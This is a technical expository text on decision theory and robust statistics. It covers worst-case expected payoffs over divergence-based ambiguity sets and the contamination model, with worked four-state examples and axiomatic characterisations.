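The worst-case belief multiplies each state's probability by exp(−π/θ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. This is exponential tilting, which actuaries call the Esscher transform. Every extra unit of payoff lowers the likelihood ratio by the same percentage. Breuer and Csiszár point out that the same belief also solves the reverse problem of minimizing divergence from P among all beliefs with its expected payoff.

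In the four-state example (payoffs 0, 4, 6 and 10) with η = 0.1, the formula gives a lower bound of 3.26 at θ = 5 and 3.36 at θ = 10. The largest lower bound is 3.40, at θ ≈ 7.83, and the worst-case belief is (0.427, 0.256, 0.198, 0.119).

As η grows, θ falls and the tilting becomes steeper. All four states keep positive probability until η reaches log 4, about 1.386, where the ball first includes the belief that assigns probability 1 to state 1. From that radius on, the worst-case expectation is 0. If the payoff is instead normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the worst-case expectation is exactly the mean minus σ√(2η), and the worst-case belief is also normal, with the same variance and a lower mean.

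### Chi-squared: mean and variance

Suppose that no likelihood ratio hits zero, so that phi*(s) = s + s²/4 in every state. The dual expression becomes

E_P[π] − θη − E_P[(μ − π)²]/(4θ).

The best μ is the mean payoff, which turns the last expectation into the variance. The best θ is then half of √(variance/η), and

worst-case expectation = mean − √(η × variance).

A shorter argument gives the same result. The change in the expected payoff is the covariance under P of the payoff and the likelihood ratio. This covariance is at least minus the product of their standard deviations, and the ball limits the ratio's standard deviation to √η, so the expected payoff can fall by at most √η times the payoff's standard deviation under P.

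In the example, the mean is 5 and the variance is 13, so the result is 5 − √1.3 = 3.86. The likelihood ratio falls in a straight line as the payoff rises:

L = 1 − (π − mean) × √(η/variance).

At η = 0.1 the ratios are 1.44, 1.09, 0.91 and 0.56. The line reaches zero at the highest payoff when η = 0.52, and for larger radii the simple formula is wrong, because it relies on a negative probability for state 4. At η = 1 it gives 1.39, while the true worst case is 1.57. A formula that holds at every radius is

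sup over c of { c − √(1 + η) × √(E_P[max(c − π, 0)²]) },

which is a special case of Melo's result for the Cressie-Read family, a family of divergences built from powers of t. In it, only payoffs below the threshold c affect the result. At η = 1 the best c is 6.86, so the payoff of 10 drops out.

### Total variation: from the best payoffs to the worst

Moving probability from one state to a worse one lowers the expected payoff by the amount moved times the difference between the two payoffs. Total variation limits only how much probability moves. The worst-case belief therefore takes η from the states with the highest payoffs, using up the best state before taking from the next, and puts all of it on the state with the lowest payoff. In the example, this gives (0.35, 0.25, 0.25, 0.15) and an expected payoff of 5 − 0.1 × 10 = 4.00.

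*Distributionally Robust Model Predictive Control with Total Variation Distance* (2022) writes the result in terms of conditional value-at-risk. For payoffs, it reads

η × (lowest payoff) + (1 − η) × (average of the lowest 1 − η share of payoffs).

Under the contamination model, the probability mass η would instead come from every state in proportion to its probability, and the expected payoff would be 4.5. On a continuous state space, "lowest payoff" means the essential infimum under P, which ignores payoffs that occur only on a set of states with probability zero.

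### Why the three answers differ

Here are the worst-case beliefs at radius 0.1:

| Ball | Payoff 0 | Payoff 4 | Payoff 6 | Payoff 10 | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P alone | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 5.00 |
| Kullback-Leibler | 0.427 | 0.256 | 0.198 | 0.119 | 3.40 |
| Chi-squared | 0.360 | 0.272 | 0.228 | 0.140 | 3.86 |
| Total variation | 0.350 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.150 | 4.00 |

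Most of the gap between the first two balls is a matter of units. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) uses the expansion phi*(s) ≈ s + s²/(2phi''(1)) for s near zero. Putting this into the dual and repeating the chi-squared calculation gives, for small radii,

worst-case expectation ≈ mean − √(2η × variance/phi''(1)).

The chi-squared ball of radius 0.2 has a worst case of 3.39, almost the same as the Kullback-Leibler ball of radius 0.1, which agrees with the earlier conversion between radii. The reverse Kullback-Leibler ball of radius 0.1 again gives 3.40, but its worst-case belief, (0.445, 0.232, 0.187, 0.135), is different and puts more weight on both extremes. Shapiro and colleagues read the approximation as a trade-off between the mean and the standard deviation. A decision maker with a small Kullback-Leibler ball ranks options almost as if they disliked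 variability, including good surprises.

The approximation does not cover total variation, whose worst case depends on the range of payoffs instead of their variance. Until the best state runs out of probability, the expected payoff falls in proportion to η, whereas for the smooth divergences it falls in proportion to √η at first. No conversion of units can make those two agree, and the ranking of the balls changes with the radius:

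| Radius | Kullback-Leibler | Chi-squared | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.49 | 4.64 | 4.90 |
| 0.1 | 3.40 | 3.86 | 4.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.58 | 2.45 | 1.00 |

So it makes little sense to call one divergence more cautious than another without naming a radius.

### Payoffs with heavy lower tails

With four states, the worst-case expectation is never below the lowest payoff. When losses have no upper limit, it can be minus infinity, even for a tiny ball.

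Let exp(−g(x)) be the probability under P of a loss above x. Suppose another belief raises this probability to q without changing the relative probabilities of losses within the range above x or within the range below it. Its Kullback-Leibler divergence from P is at most q × g(x), and losses above x contribute at least qx to its expected loss. A ball of radius η therefore allows q = η/g(x), which gives a contribution of at least ηx/g(x). If g grows at least as fast as x, as it does for exponential and normal tails, ηx/g(x) stays bounded as x increases. For a lognormal loss, g grows only like (log x)², so the contribution can be made arbitrarily large by choosing a large enough x.

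Suppose a loss follows a Pareto distribution, exceeding x with probability 1/x² for every x above 1, so its expected value is 2. Raising the probability of a loss above one million from 10⁻¹² to 0.001 gives a distribution whose Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original is only about 0.02, but the expected loss rises to about 2,000.

The dual formula turns this into a test. The worst-case expectation is finite exactly when E_P[phi*((μ − π)/θ)] is finite for some μ and some θ > 0. Three cases follow:

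- For Kullback-Leibler, E_P[exp(−π/θ)] must be finite for some θ. If it is infinite for all of them, Breuer and Csiszár show that the worst case is minus infinity at every positive radius.
- For polynomial divergences, where phi grows like t^p with p > 1, losses need a finite moment of order p/(p − 1). Chi-squared has p = 2 and needs a finite variance.
- For total variation and −log t, phi* is infinite beyond some point, so payoffs must have a lower bound.

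The Pareto loss above has infinite variance, so its worst-case expectation over the chi-squared ball is also infinite. A polynomial divergence with p = 3 gives a finite worst-case expectation because it requires only a finite moment of order 3/2, which this loss has.

A worst-case expectation can be finite even when no belief in the ball attains it. For example, suppose the loss −π has a density under P proportional to e^(−x)/x³ for x above 1. Then E_P[exp(−π/θ)] is finite for θ ≥ 1 and infinite for θ < 1. Once the radius η passes a certain value, the best θ stays at 1 and the worst-case expectation falls linearly in η. Breuer and Csiszár prove that no belief in the ball attains it at these radii.

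### Matching phi to the tail

A larger p makes the worst case finite for more distributions, but it does so by leaving heavy-tailed beliefs out of the ball. Kruse, Schneider and Schweizer (2015), in *What's in a ball?*, work out which tails each ball admits. Around a normal distribution, a chi-squared ball can contain normal distributions with up to twice the variance, but nothing with an exponential or heavier tail. Anyone who uses such a ball in effect assumes that P has the right kind of tail, which is often in doubt in finance or insurance.

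Shrinking the radius doesn't fix a ball that allows overly heavy tails. Kruse and colleagues show that if a heavier-tailed belief has finite divergence from P, then every ball around P, however small, contains a belief with the same kind of tail. This is because reducing the heavier-tailed belief's share in a mixture with P reduces the mixture's divergence from P but doesn't change the shape of its tail.

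They conclude that Kullback-Leibler divergence suits light-tailed reference beliefs and polynomial divergences suit power laws such as the Pareto. Lognormal distributions, and Weibull distributions with heavier-than-exponential tails, fall between the two. For these they construct a phi that grows faster than t log t but more slowly than any power t^p with p > 1. For one lognormal distribution, phi is proportional to t exp(d√(log t)) for large t, up to an added constant. The ball then contains, roughly, the beliefs under which losses have a finite moment of order d, with d > 1, and the worst-case expectation is finite.

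The user still has to pick d. Kruse and colleagues think a risk engineer usually knows what is realistic, but they also stress that a heavy tail is hard to estimate from limited data. I would treat d as a judgment, like the radius, and try several values.

Many institutions judge losses by a risk measure other than the expectation, which makes the match harder. Jin, Laeven and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing Uncertainty Sets for Robust Risk Measures*, study the worst case of a risk measure over a phi-divergence ball. They describe the risk measure by one divergence, phi₁, and the ball by another, phi₂. The dual then contains the nested conjugate phi₂*(phi₁*(·)), whose expectation under P determines whether the worst case is finite.

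For conditional value-at-risk, phi₁* grows in a straight line, so the test is the same as for a plain expectation. Entropic risk, the logarithm of E[exp(loss)], has an exponential phi₁* and is far more sensitive. Their results for losses without an upper limit are:

| Risk measure and ball | Normal | Weibull | Lognormal | Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional value-at-risk, Kullback-Leibler | Finite | Depends on parameters | Infinite | Infinite |
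| Conditional value-at-risk, polynomial with p > 1 | Finite | Finite | Finite | Depends on parameters |
| Entropic risk, Kullback-Leibler | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite |
| Entropic risk, polynomial with p > 1 | Finite | Depends on parameters | Infinite | Infinite |

When the standard choices fail, Jin and colleagues first pick a phi₂* that grows slowly enough for the expectation to be finite, and then recover phi₂ from it. The dual stays easy to compute because it uses phi₂* rather than phi₂.

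The failure is easy to miss because a finite sample always has a largest loss and so gives a finite answer. Jin and colleagues demonstrate this with the Pareto loss above, whose true conditional value-at-risk at the 97.5% level is 12.65. With a radius of 0.02 and ordinary samples of 500 to 6,000 losses, the Kullback-Leibler ball gave worst cases between 10 and 44, compared with 9 to 27 for the polynomial ball with p = 3. When they instead drew more of the sample from the tail and reweighted it to match P, the polynomial results stayed between 24 and 34, while the Kullback-Leibler results ranged from 107 to 71,323.

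In the same example, the estimate from 1,000 samples without robustness was 9.79, well below the true value. The polynomial ball with a radius of 0.007 gave 13.00, just above it. This is one data set from one distribution, so it doesn't show that 0.007 is a good radius in general.

### Choosing what to learn under a doubtful prior

The dual is most useful when someone has to choose an option as well as evaluate it. The original problem is then to maximize, over options, the minimum expectation over beliefs in the ball. Replacing that minimum with the dual's supremum gives a single maximization over the option and the two multipliers jointly.

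Melo applies this to rational inattention, a theory of people who can learn about their options before choosing but find learning costly. In the standard model, the cost is proportional to the Shannon mutual information between the state and the choice, which measures how closely the choice tracks the state. Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay showed in 2015 that the person's problem then reduces to picking x, the overall probability of choosing each action. The value of x in a given state is

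H(x, state) = ξ log(sum over actions a of x_a exp(u(a, state)/ξ)),

where u is the payoff and ξ is the cost of information. With a known prior, the person maximizes the expectation of H. Melo's decision maker maximizes its lowest expectation over a phi-divergence ball of priors. H simply takes the place of π in the dual formula, and because H is concave in x, the whole problem is a concave maximization over x, θ and μ.

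In Melo's main example, a consumer picks one of five insurance plans, exactly one of which is right. The plans' prior probabilities of being right are 0.42, 0.23, 0.16, 0.11 and 0.08, and the gain from the right plan is ξ log 2. The ball is defined by Kullback-Leibler divergence. Melo reports results by the multiplier θ. The radii below follow from the worst-case priors at those values of θ.

| θ/ξ | Approximate radius | Plans with a positive chance of being chosen | Overall probability of choosing plan 1 |
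|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ | 0 | 1, 2 | 0.938 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 1, 2 | 0.797 |
| 1 | 0.025 | 1 to 3 | 0.697 |
| 0.5 | 0.062 | 1 to 4 | 0.571 |
| 0.25 | 0.110 | 1 to 5 | 0.431 |

A consumer who trusts the prior ignores the three plans least likely to be right, and does badly if one of them is. Exponential tilting raises the probability of the states in which this happens, so considering more plans becomes worthwhile as the ball grows. Melo proves that in this kind of problem, with a Kullback-Leibler ball, doubt about the prior never shrinks the set of options considered.

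The shape of the ball affects how the choice probabilities spread across plans. Melo repeats the example with a ball whose only constraint is a cap of 1/β on the likelihood ratio. As β falls, plans 1 and 2 become equally likely at β = 0.81, and plan 3 joins them at 0.67, plan 4 at 0.52 and plan 5 at 0.40. With the Kullback-Leibler ball, the probabilities move closer together but never become equal, because the worst-case prior changes smoothly with H and never reduces a state's probability to zero.

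## The contamination model and the divergence that generates it

The last ball in Melo's insurance example capped the likelihood ratio from above. The contamination model bounds it from below instead. Its ambiguity set contains every mixture

Q = (1 − η)P + ηR,

where η is a fixed weight between 0 and 1 and R is any distribution absolutely continuous with respect to P. Someone with this set gives P a weight of 1 − η and accepts that almost any other belief might deserve the rest.

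### From gross errors to doubtful priors

*The Use of Previous Experience in Reaching Statistical Decisions* (Hodges and Lehmann, 1952) proposes a compromise between two rules. The first minimises the average risk (expected loss) under a guessed prior, which may turn out badly if the guess is wrong. The second, Wald's minimax rule, ignores the guess and minimises the largest risk. The compromise minimises the average risk under the guessed prior, but only among procedures whose largest risk exceeds the minimax level by no more than a chosen amount.

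If we replace that limit with a price, as Lagrange multipliers do, the statistician minimises

(1 − η) × (average risk under P) + η × (largest risk),

where η is larger the smaller the permitted excess. The largest risk is also the highest average risk that any distribution R can produce. The sum is therefore the highest average risk over all mixtures (1 − η)P + ηR, here with no restriction on R. Kopylov (2009), in *Choice deferral and ambiguity aversion*, traces the contamination structure to this paper.

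In 1964 Peter Huber made the mixture central to robust statistics, using it to model doubt about the data rather than about a prior. In his model, most observations follow a normal distribution, but a fraction η come from an unknown distribution, for instance because of gross recording errors. Even a little contamination can greatly increase the variance of the sample mean. If one observation in twenty has a standard deviation ten times larger than the rest, the variance is about six times as large as it would be without contamination. Huber found the estimator with the smallest worst-case variance in large samples when the contamination is symmetric. It penalises small deviations by their square, as least squares does, but large ones only in proportion to their size. Hampel (1992), in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, credits Huber with the first comprehensive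 mathematical definition of a model that is only approximately valid.

Robust Bayesian analysis applied the contamination to the prior again. Berger's *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis* describes the field as the study of how sensitive Bayesian answers are to uncertain inputs. In *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, Berger and Berliner (1986) take P to be a prior that the statistician has elicited and η to be the amount of error in it that seems possible. They study how far the posterior probability of a set can vary over the mixtures. They also use the data to select the prior in the class that makes the observations most likely.

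Economists use the same mixtures as ambiguity sets for the maxmin rule, and Kopylov lists examples from asset pricing, search and insurance. In statistics, η measures how wrong P might be. Kopylov points out that in his theory it instead measures how strongly a person's choices respond to ambiguity, so two people with the same information can have different values of η.

### Why a floor on the likelihood ratio gives the mixtures

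A belief Q is one of these mixtures exactly when Q ≪ P and its likelihood ratio dQ/dP is at least 1 − η, except on an event of P-probability zero. Baik and Hwang prove this for their auction model, and the argument is short. Let η be positive, since at η = 0 the set contains only P.

Suppose first that Q = (1 − η)P + ηR with R ≪ P. An event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under R, and hence under Q, so Q ≪ P. The likelihood ratio is

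dQ/dP = 1 − η + η · dR/dP,

which is at least 1 − η because dR/dP is never negative.

For the other direction, suppose that Q ≪ P and dQ/dP ≥ 1 − η. Only one candidate for R can complete the mixture, namely

R = [Q − (1 − η)P]/η.

We have to check that this is a probability distribution and that it is absolutely continuous with respect to P:

- The whole space gets [1 − (1 − η)]/η = 1.
- An event A gets (1/η) times the integral of dQ/dP − (1 − η) over A with respect to P. The floor makes the integrand non-negative, so R(A) ≥ 0.
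- If P(A) = 0, then Q(A) = 0 as well, so R(A) = 0.

R is countably additive because P and Q are. Rearranging its definition gives Q = (1 − η)P + ηR, which completes the proof.

Only the second check can fail. The four-state Q = (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) has a smallest likelihood ratio of 0.4. When η = 0.6, the floor is also 0.4, and R = (1/2, 1/3, 1/6, 0). When η = 0.5, the formula would give state 4 a probability of −0.05, so no R exists and Q lies outside the set.

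To describe the set as a ball, let the distance from P be the largest shortfall of the likelihood ratio below 1:

D(Q‖P) = ess sup (1 − dQ/dP) if Q ≪ P, and D(Q‖P) = ∞ if not.

Baik and Hwang call this the contamination divergence. The essential supremum is the smallest number that 1 − dQ/dP exceeds only on an event of P-probability zero. An ordinary supremum would not be well defined, because we can change dQ/dP on such an event without changing Q. The four-state Q is at distance 0.6.

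The condition D(Q‖P) ≤ η is equivalent to dQ/dP ≥ 1 − η, so the ball of radius η is the contamination model. The shortfall 1 − dQ/dP averages to zero under P, so its largest value is at least zero, and equals zero only if Q = P. The shortfall cannot exceed 1, so the ball of radius 1 contains every belief absolutely continuous with respect to P. The divergence also has the properties that Baik and Hwang need when they restrict beliefs to coarser information.

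### The lowest expected payoff

For any mixture, the expected payoff is

E_Q[π] = (1 − η)E_P[π] + ηE_R[π].

R affects only the second term. Because R ≪ P, E_R[π] cannot be lower than the essential infimum of π. R can come as close to it as we like, since for any δ > 0 the payoffs less than δ above the essential infimum have positive probability under P, and R can put all its weight there. Hence

worst-case expectation = (1 − η)E_P[π] + η · ess inf π.

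In the four-state example, with payoffs 0, 4, 6 and 10 and η = 0.1, the worst-case expected payoff is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5. The worst-case belief, (0.325, 0.225, 0.225, 0.225), reduces each reference probability by a tenth and adds the remaining 0.1 to state 1.

The worst case depends only on the mean and the lowest payoff. Changing the payoffs to 0, 0, 10 and 10 leaves it at 4.5, although the option is riskier. With a chi-squared ball of radius 0.1, the worst case is 3.86 for the original option and 3.42 for the riskier one. For a bet that pays 1 if an event occurs and 0 otherwise, the formula gives (1 − η) times the event's probability under P, provided that probability is below 1. The person therefore ranks such bets by P alone, as Kopylov notes, but pays less for them than their expected payoffs under P.

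A worst-case belief may not exist on a continuous state space, as with some phi-divergence balls. If P is uniform between 0 and 1 and the payoff equals the state, the worst-case expected payoff at η = 0.1 is 0.45, but no belief attains it, because R cannot put its weight on the single point 0. If payoffs have no lower bound, the worst-case expected payoff is minus infinity for every positive η.

Without the requirement R ≪ P, R could be a point mass at 0. The set would then contain every Q with Q(A) ≥ (1 − η)P(A) for all events A, including beliefs that assign probability up to η to events impossible under P. The formula would use the ordinary infimum instead of the essential infimum. The two infima are equal when there are finitely many states, all possible under P, or when the payoff is continuous and P gives positive probability to every interval of states.

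The worst cases with and without the restriction R ≪ P can also be far apart. Let P again be uniform between 0 and 1, and let the payoff be 1 everywhere except at the single state 0.5, where it is −1,000. With η = 0.1, the worst case is 1 if R ≪ P and −99.1 if R is unrestricted. Someone who chooses a continuous P usually does not mean for a single point to matter this much, which favours the restriction. The unrestricted version suits someone who fears that P wrongly assigns zero probability to something possible.

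### In what sense this is a phi-divergence

No single phi gives a divergence equal to the contamination divergence, because a phi-divergence is an average under P and the contamination divergence is an essential supremum. For example, suppose an event has probability 0.001 under P, and Q halves that probability and scales up the rest of P to compensate. The Kullback-Leibler divergence of Q from P is about 0.00015, and it shrinks towards zero for rarer events. The contamination divergence is 0.5 however rare the event is.

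Each ball taken by itself is a different matter. Fix η and define

phi(t) = 0 if t ≥ 1 − η, and phi(t) = ∞ if t < 1 − η.

This function is convex, with phi(1) = 0. Its average under P is 0 if the likelihood ratio never falls below the floor and infinite otherwise, so a ball of any finite radius is the contamination set. Because phi determines the size of the set, a different η requires a different phi.

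The dual formula from the previous section applies to this phi and gives the same worst case. The conjugate of phi is phi*(s) = (1 − η)s for s ≤ 0 and infinite for s > 0, so the multiplier μ cannot exceed the essential infimum of the payoff. For a permitted μ, the dual expression tends to ημ + (1 − η)E_P[π] as the multiplier θ on the divergence constraint goes to zero. Setting μ to its highest permitted value gives the formula above.

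The extended-valued phi also accounts for the two versions of the model. Under the general definition of a phi-divergence, each unit of probability on states impossible under P adds the limit of phi(t)/t as t grows to the divergence, and this limit is zero here. The ball under this definition is the set with unrestricted R, and restricting the ball to distributions absolutely continuous with respect to P gives the set with R ≪ P.

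Could a phi with only finite values do the same job? On an atomless space, one in which every event of positive probability splits into less likely ones, it cannot do so at any positive radius if η is between 0 and 1. To prove this, choose a number c strictly between 0 and 1 − η and an event with a small probability p under P. Let Q have likelihood ratio c on the event and (1 − cp)/(1 − p) elsewhere. The divergence of Q from P is

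p · phi(c) + (1 − p) · phi((1 − cp)/(1 − p)).

As p goes to zero, the first term vanishes because phi(c) is finite, and the second vanishes because phi is continuous at 1 and phi(1) = 0. So every ball of positive radius contains such a Q when p is small enough, even though Q violates the floor.

Both qualifications are needed. With two equally likely states, the contamination set is the total variation ball of radius η/2. At radius zero, a finite function does generate the contamination set, since the average of max(1 − η − t, 0) is zero exactly when the likelihood ratio t stays at or above 1 − η.

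A closer relative is the Rényi divergence, a family with an order α. With finitely many states, the Rényi divergence of P from Q is

log(sum of p_i^α · q_i^(1−α))/(α − 1).

As α tends to 1 it becomes the Kullback-Leibler divergence of P from Q, which is the phi-divergence with −log t. As α grows without limit, the state with the largest p_i/q_i dominates the sum, and the divergence tends to the logarithm of that ratio. The largest value of p_i/q_i is 1 divided by the smallest likelihood ratio of Q to P, so

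contamination divergence of Q from P = 1 − exp(−(Rényi divergence of infinite order of P from Q)).

The order of the two beliefs is reversed on the right-hand side. For the four-state Q, the largest p_i/q_i is 0.25/0.1 = 2.5. Its logarithm is 0.916, and 1 − exp(−0.916) gives back 0.6. A contamination set of size η is thus a reversed Rényi ball of radius −log(1 − η).

### Comparison with other sets

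Every belief in the contamination set is within total variation distance η of P. Since Q − P = η(R − P), no event's probability can change by more than η. But some beliefs within that distance are outside the contamination set. The worst-case belief in the total variation ball of radius 0.1 was (0.35, 0.25, 0.25, 0.15), whose last likelihood ratio is 0.6, below the contamination set's floor of 0.9.

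For phi-divergences in general, we can work out how large a ball has to be to contain the set. Let L be the limit of phi(t)/t as t grows. A convex phi never rises more steeply than L, so for t ≥ 1 − η

phi(t) ≤ phi(1 − η) + L × (t − 1 + η).

Averaging under P, with the likelihood ratio in place of t, gives the bound

D(Q‖P) ≤ phi(1 − η) + ηL.

On an atomless space, beliefs come arbitrarily close to this bound as R concentrates on rarer and rarer events. For total variation the bound is η/2 + η/2 = η, as before. For −log t it is −log(1 − η), or about 0.105 at η = 0.1. For Kullback-Leibler and chi-squared, L is infinite, so no ball of either kind contains the contamination set. The contamination set also contains no Kullback-Leibler ball of positive radius, because every such ball includes beliefs that halve the probability of a rare event. With finitely many states, all possible under P, a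 large enough ball of either kind does contain the contamination set. In the four-state example, the contamination set with η = 0.1 fits inside a Kullback-Leibler ball of radius 0.0142.

Some sets bound the likelihood ratio on both sides. Baik and Hwang (2022), in *Revenue Comparisons of Auctions with Ambiguity Averse Sellers*, let it range from 1 − αη to 1 + βη and obtain the contamination model by setting α = 1 and letting β go to infinity. With a floor a below 1 and a cap b above 1, the worst-case belief raises the ratio to b on the lowest payoffs and lowers it to a on the rest. The ratio has to average 1, so the lowest payoffs that get the higher ratio make up a share m = (1 − a)/(b − a) of the probability, and

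worst-case expectation = a × E_P[π] + (1 − a) × (average of the lowest share m of payoffs).

As b grows, m shrinks to zero and the last average becomes the essential infimum. With a = 0.9 and b = 1.2, the four-state option is worth 4.6. Raising the cap b to 1.3 or more lowers the value to 4.5, because the contamination model's worst-case belief has no ratio above 1.3 in this example.

The difference between these sets is easiest to see in one unlikely event. Suppose it has probability 0.05 under P, on an atomless space:

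| Set | Lowest probability | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination, η = 0.1 | 0.045 | 0.145 |
| Likelihood ratio between 0.9 and 2 | 0.045 | 0.100 |
| Total variation, radius 0.1 | 0 | 0.150 |
| Kullback-Leibler, radius 0.1 | 0 | 0.173 |

A person who uses the contamination model keeps at least 90% of the probability P gives to any event, but will consider raising an unlikely event's probability a great deal. The model therefore fits the worry that P has overlooked something, but not the worry that P exaggerates a particular danger or opportunity.

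A person with any of these sets cannot regard some states as better understood than others, the same limitation that Ellsberg's urn exposed in phi-divergence balls. Baik and Hwang point out that the sets are "rearrangement invariant", meaning that a belief in the set stays there when its likelihood ratios are moved between states of equal P-probability. By a result of Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini, this is equivalent to the person being indifferent between any two options with the same distribution of payoffs under P. In the four-state example, the payoffs 0, 4, 6, 10 and 10, 6, 4, 0 are therefore worth the same.

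### Axioms with η given in advance

In *An axiomatic approach to ε-contamination*, Nishimura and Ozaki (2006) characterise the agent who uses this rule by the agent's choices. The agent is (1 − η) × 100% sure of one probability measure and fears that otherwise they are left "perfectly ignorant about the true measure". The axioms below follow their 2002 working paper, with payoffs in units of utility.

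Five of the axioms come from David Schmeidler's theory of Choquet expected utility. Four of them require a complete and transitive ranking, continuity, a preference for options that pay more in every state, and at least one strict preference. Under the fifth, mixing two options with a third can reverse their ranking only if two of the three options rank some pair of states in opposite ways. A person who satisfies these axioms evaluates options with a capacity, which assigns numbers to events as a probability does but need not be additive. The contamination model is the case in which each event A has capacity (1 − η)P(A), except the whole space, which has capacity 1.

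The two new axioms involve η. The first says that an option is never better than a lottery paying its best payoff with probability 1 − η and its worst with probability η. From this, Nishimura and Ozaki show that every option f has a sure payoff y(f) such that the person is indifferent between f and a lottery paying y(f) with probability 1 − η and the worst payoff of f with probability η. For the payoffs 0, 4, 6 and 10 at η = 0.1, the value 4.5 equals 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0, so y(f) is 5, the expected payoff under P.

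The second new axiom requires y to behave as an expected payoff would. The y of a mixture is the same mixture of the y's, and an option that pays more in every state has a y at least as high. Once we set aside the weight η on the worst payoff, what remains must therefore obey ordinary expected utility. The proof defines a second ranking by y(f), shows that this ranking satisfies Anscombe and Aumann's axioms for expected utility, and obtains a unique probability P from their theorem. At η = 0, the axioms reduce to Anscombe and Aumann's.

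Because η appears in the axioms, a test of them has to specify it. Suppose the person's true η is 0.1 and we test with 0.2. The options 0, 4, 6, 10 and 10, 6, 4, 0 are each worth 4.5, and solving 0.8y = 4.5 gives y = 5.625 for both. Their equal mixture pays 5 for certain, so its y is 5, which violates the second new axiom. With η = 0.1, y is 5 for all three. An observer could in principle search for the η that passes, but the axioms don't define η in terms of behaviour.

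*Cominimum Additive Operators* (Kajii, Kojima and Ui, 2006) avoids this by putting the condition on hedging. On a finite state space and with a convex capacity (one that reflects aversion to uncertainty), the contamination form holds if and only if the value of f + g equals the sum of their separate values whenever the options f and g share a worst state. Two such options cannot protect each other against that state, which is the only one the person singles out. The options 0, 4, 6, 10 and 10, 6, 4, 0 have different worst states, and their sum is worth 10, compared with 4.5 + 4.5 = 9 when they are valued separately.

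Kajii and colleagues also restrict R to distributions that give probability 1 to a chosen event. This is enough to recover Ellsberg's choices. Suppose P = (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) for red, black and yellow, η = 1/3, and R is restricted to black and yellow. Every mixture then gives red exactly 1/3, while black ranges from 1/6 to 1/2. The lowest chances of winning bets I, II, III and IV are 1/3, 1/6, 1/2 and 2/3, so the person prefers I to II and IV to III. The set can produce these choices, unlike phi-divergence balls, because it is no longer rearrangement invariant.

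However, the example's P gives red a probability of 1/2, which nobody who has read the description of the urn would believe. We get the same set by mixing the uniform distribution over the three colours, in equal parts, with each distribution that gives red a probability of 1/3. We therefore cannot identify the person's own P and η from the ambiguity set alone.

### Deriving η from choices

Kopylov solves this problem by observing more behaviour. Besides the usual choices, which a person has to make now, he considers choices that the person may postpone until better information arrives. A firm preference for f over g means choosing f now even with the option to wait. If someone is about to announce the contents of Ellsberg's urn, it makes sense to wait before choosing between a bet on red and a bet on black, but not before choosing a bet on black or yellow over a bet on red.

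In his theorem, the person firmly prefers f to g when the expected payoff of f is at least as high under every belief in a set Δ, the beliefs that the person might hold later. When there is no option to wait, the value of f has the form of Ellsberg's compromise:

(1 − η)E_P[f] + η × (lowest expected payoff of f over Δ),

with P in Δ. The contamination model with unrestricted R is the case in which Δ contains every probability distribution. Such a person postpones any choice between two options unless one is at least as good in every state. To get the version with R ≪ P, let Δ contain only distributions that give probability zero to every event impossible under P. (Like Nishimura and Ozaki, Kopylov allows finitely additive probabilities.)

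His main axiom, Cautious Independence, concerns how well one option hedges another. An option's guaranteed payoff is its lowest expected payoff over Δ. Mixing f with h may raise the guaranteed payoff above the average of the two separate guarantees, and the gain measures how well h hedges f. The axiom requires that if f is at least as good as g, and h hedges f at least as well as it hedges g, then f mixed with h is at least as good as g mixed with h. When h is a sure payoff, it hedges neither, and the axiom becomes Gilboa and Schmeidler's condition on mixing with constants. When h is g itself, the axiom becomes their uncertainty aversion condition.

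Δ, P and η are then unique, except when η = 1 and P plays no role. We can calculate η from betting rates. For an event A, let v(A) be the highest chance of winning a prize in an objective lottery that the person would give up now for a bet on A, and v*(A) the highest that the person would give up even with the option to wait. Then

η = [1 − v(A) − v(not A)]/[1 − v*(A) − v*(not A)].

In the second description of the urn, the chances are equal and η = 1/2. If A is the event that the ball is black, then v(A) = 1/6 and v(not A) = 1/2, and their sum falls short of 1 by 1/3. The firm rates are v*(A) = 0 and v*(not A) = 1/3, and their sum falls short of 1 by 2/3. Dividing the first gap by the second gives η = 1/2, and P(A) = [v(A) − ηv*(A)]/(1 − η) then gives black its probability of 1/3. When Δ contains every distribution, both firm rates are zero for any event that is neither certain nor impossible,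 so η = 1 − v(A) − v(not A).

These formulas divide by small numbers when η is close to 1 or v is close to v*, and Kopylov warns that measurement errors then matter a great deal. There is little direct evidence on η. He cites a 1964 experiment in which Becker and Brownson gave people intervals of possible probabilities and estimated an average weight of 0.768 on the least favourable probability. That weight applies to the worst case within a stated interval, so it is not evidence for a weight of that size on the worst imaginable payoff. Later experiments gave mixed results.

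### The objection that R can be absurd

R can put all its probability on a single unlikely outcome, which few people would accept as a serious description of the world. This matters under a maxmin rule because the worst case always uses the most extreme R available.

Suppose the four-state example had a fifth state with a payoff of −1,000 and a probability under P of one in a million, taken in proportion from the other states. The expected payoff under P would stay at about 5, but the worst case with η = 0.1 would drop from 4.5 to −95.5. If we then lowered the new state's probability to zero, the worst case would return to 4.5. So a decision may depend on whether P gives a disaster a tiny probability or none, which few people consider when they write down a distribution. The total variation ball of radius 0.1 has the same weakness, with a worst case of about −96, while the worst case for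 the Kullback-Leibler ball of that radius is about −7.

Robust Bayesian statisticians respond by restricting R. Berger and Berliner consider contaminations that are symmetric with a single peak, and contaminations that leave the whole mixture with a single peak. *Ranges of Posterior Measures for Priors with Unimodal Contaminations* (Sivaganesan and Berger, 1989) shows how far posterior means, variances and probabilities can vary when R has a single peak.

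How much this helps depends on the question. Let P be a standard normal distribution and η = 0.1, and require R to be symmetric with its peak at 0. The highest probability of a value between 3 and 3.1 is then about 0.002, compared with 0.100 when R is unrestricted. The highest probability of a value above 3, though, only falls from 0.101 to 0.051, because R can be extremely spread out. Single-peakedness removes spikes but not heavy tails, and losses often lie in the tails. It also requires states with a natural order, which the colours in an urn don't have.

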